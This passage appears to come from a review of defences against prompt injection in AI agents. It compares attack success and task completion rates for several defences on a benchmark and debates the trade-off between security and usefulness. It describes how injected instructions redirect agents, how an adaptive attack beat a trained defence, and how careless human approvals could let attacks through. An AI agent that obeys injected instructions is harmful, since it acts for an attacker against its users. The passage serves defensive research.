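Li and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to follow. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent more tools to choose from. The table shows results for two of the models they tested.

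| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
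| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its plan can't change after the agent reads something new. Progent can update its permissions, but the model that writes its policies made mistakes when choosing permissions for a large set of tools. These mistakes accumulated until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool.

Li and colleagues favour training the model to resist injection. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. That looks like the best balance in the study, but the attack was a fixed template, and Nasr and colleagues had already beaten Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo with an adaptive search. The training may also have improved the model's ability to complete tasks, since the Llama model it is based on completed only 10.0% of them with no attack.

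AgentDyn is extreme in the other direction, because it contains no tasks that an agent can plan in advance, whereas a real office has many. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. That made the runs comparable, but asking the user is how a strict design usually continues when its rules block something.

### The dispute over usefulness

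*Learning to Inject* (2026) says that systems with strict boundaries, such as CaMeL, "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice". *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads, such as following the setup instructions in a project's manual. Asking a person to approve those actions makes these tasks possible again but gives up much of the automation. Independent reruns of CaMeL have also repeatedly scored below the 77% first reported on AgentDojo. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a less rigid design, measured CaMeL at 30%.

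Supporters answer that a guardrail can't guarantee anything about a payment or a deletion, and that much of the lost usefulness comes from weak planners. SPIDES is their best recent evidence. It completed 67.1% to 86.1% of benign tasks, depending on the model, and had the highest completion rate of any tested configuration on two of the five models. This was partly accidental, because SPIDES hid private attachments that triggered the model provider's safety filters when the undefended agent showed them to the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for a system called RANDORI.

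Both sides are right, but about different tasks. Better models write better plans, but they can't plan for tasks like Alice's emailed to-do list without reading the data. How much this limit matters depends on how often people give agents such tasks, which neither AgentDojo nor AgentDyn measures.

More flexible designs can also use many more tokens. Foerster and colleagues found that their CaMeL-based agent for operating a computer used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because its planner reread the whole history at every step.

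The comparison also depends on how much help the user gives. AgentDyn allows no user help. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and Zverev and colleagues assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If SPIDES users were equally careless, its task success rates would change little, but an attacker would have a good chance of getting any action that needs approval approved.
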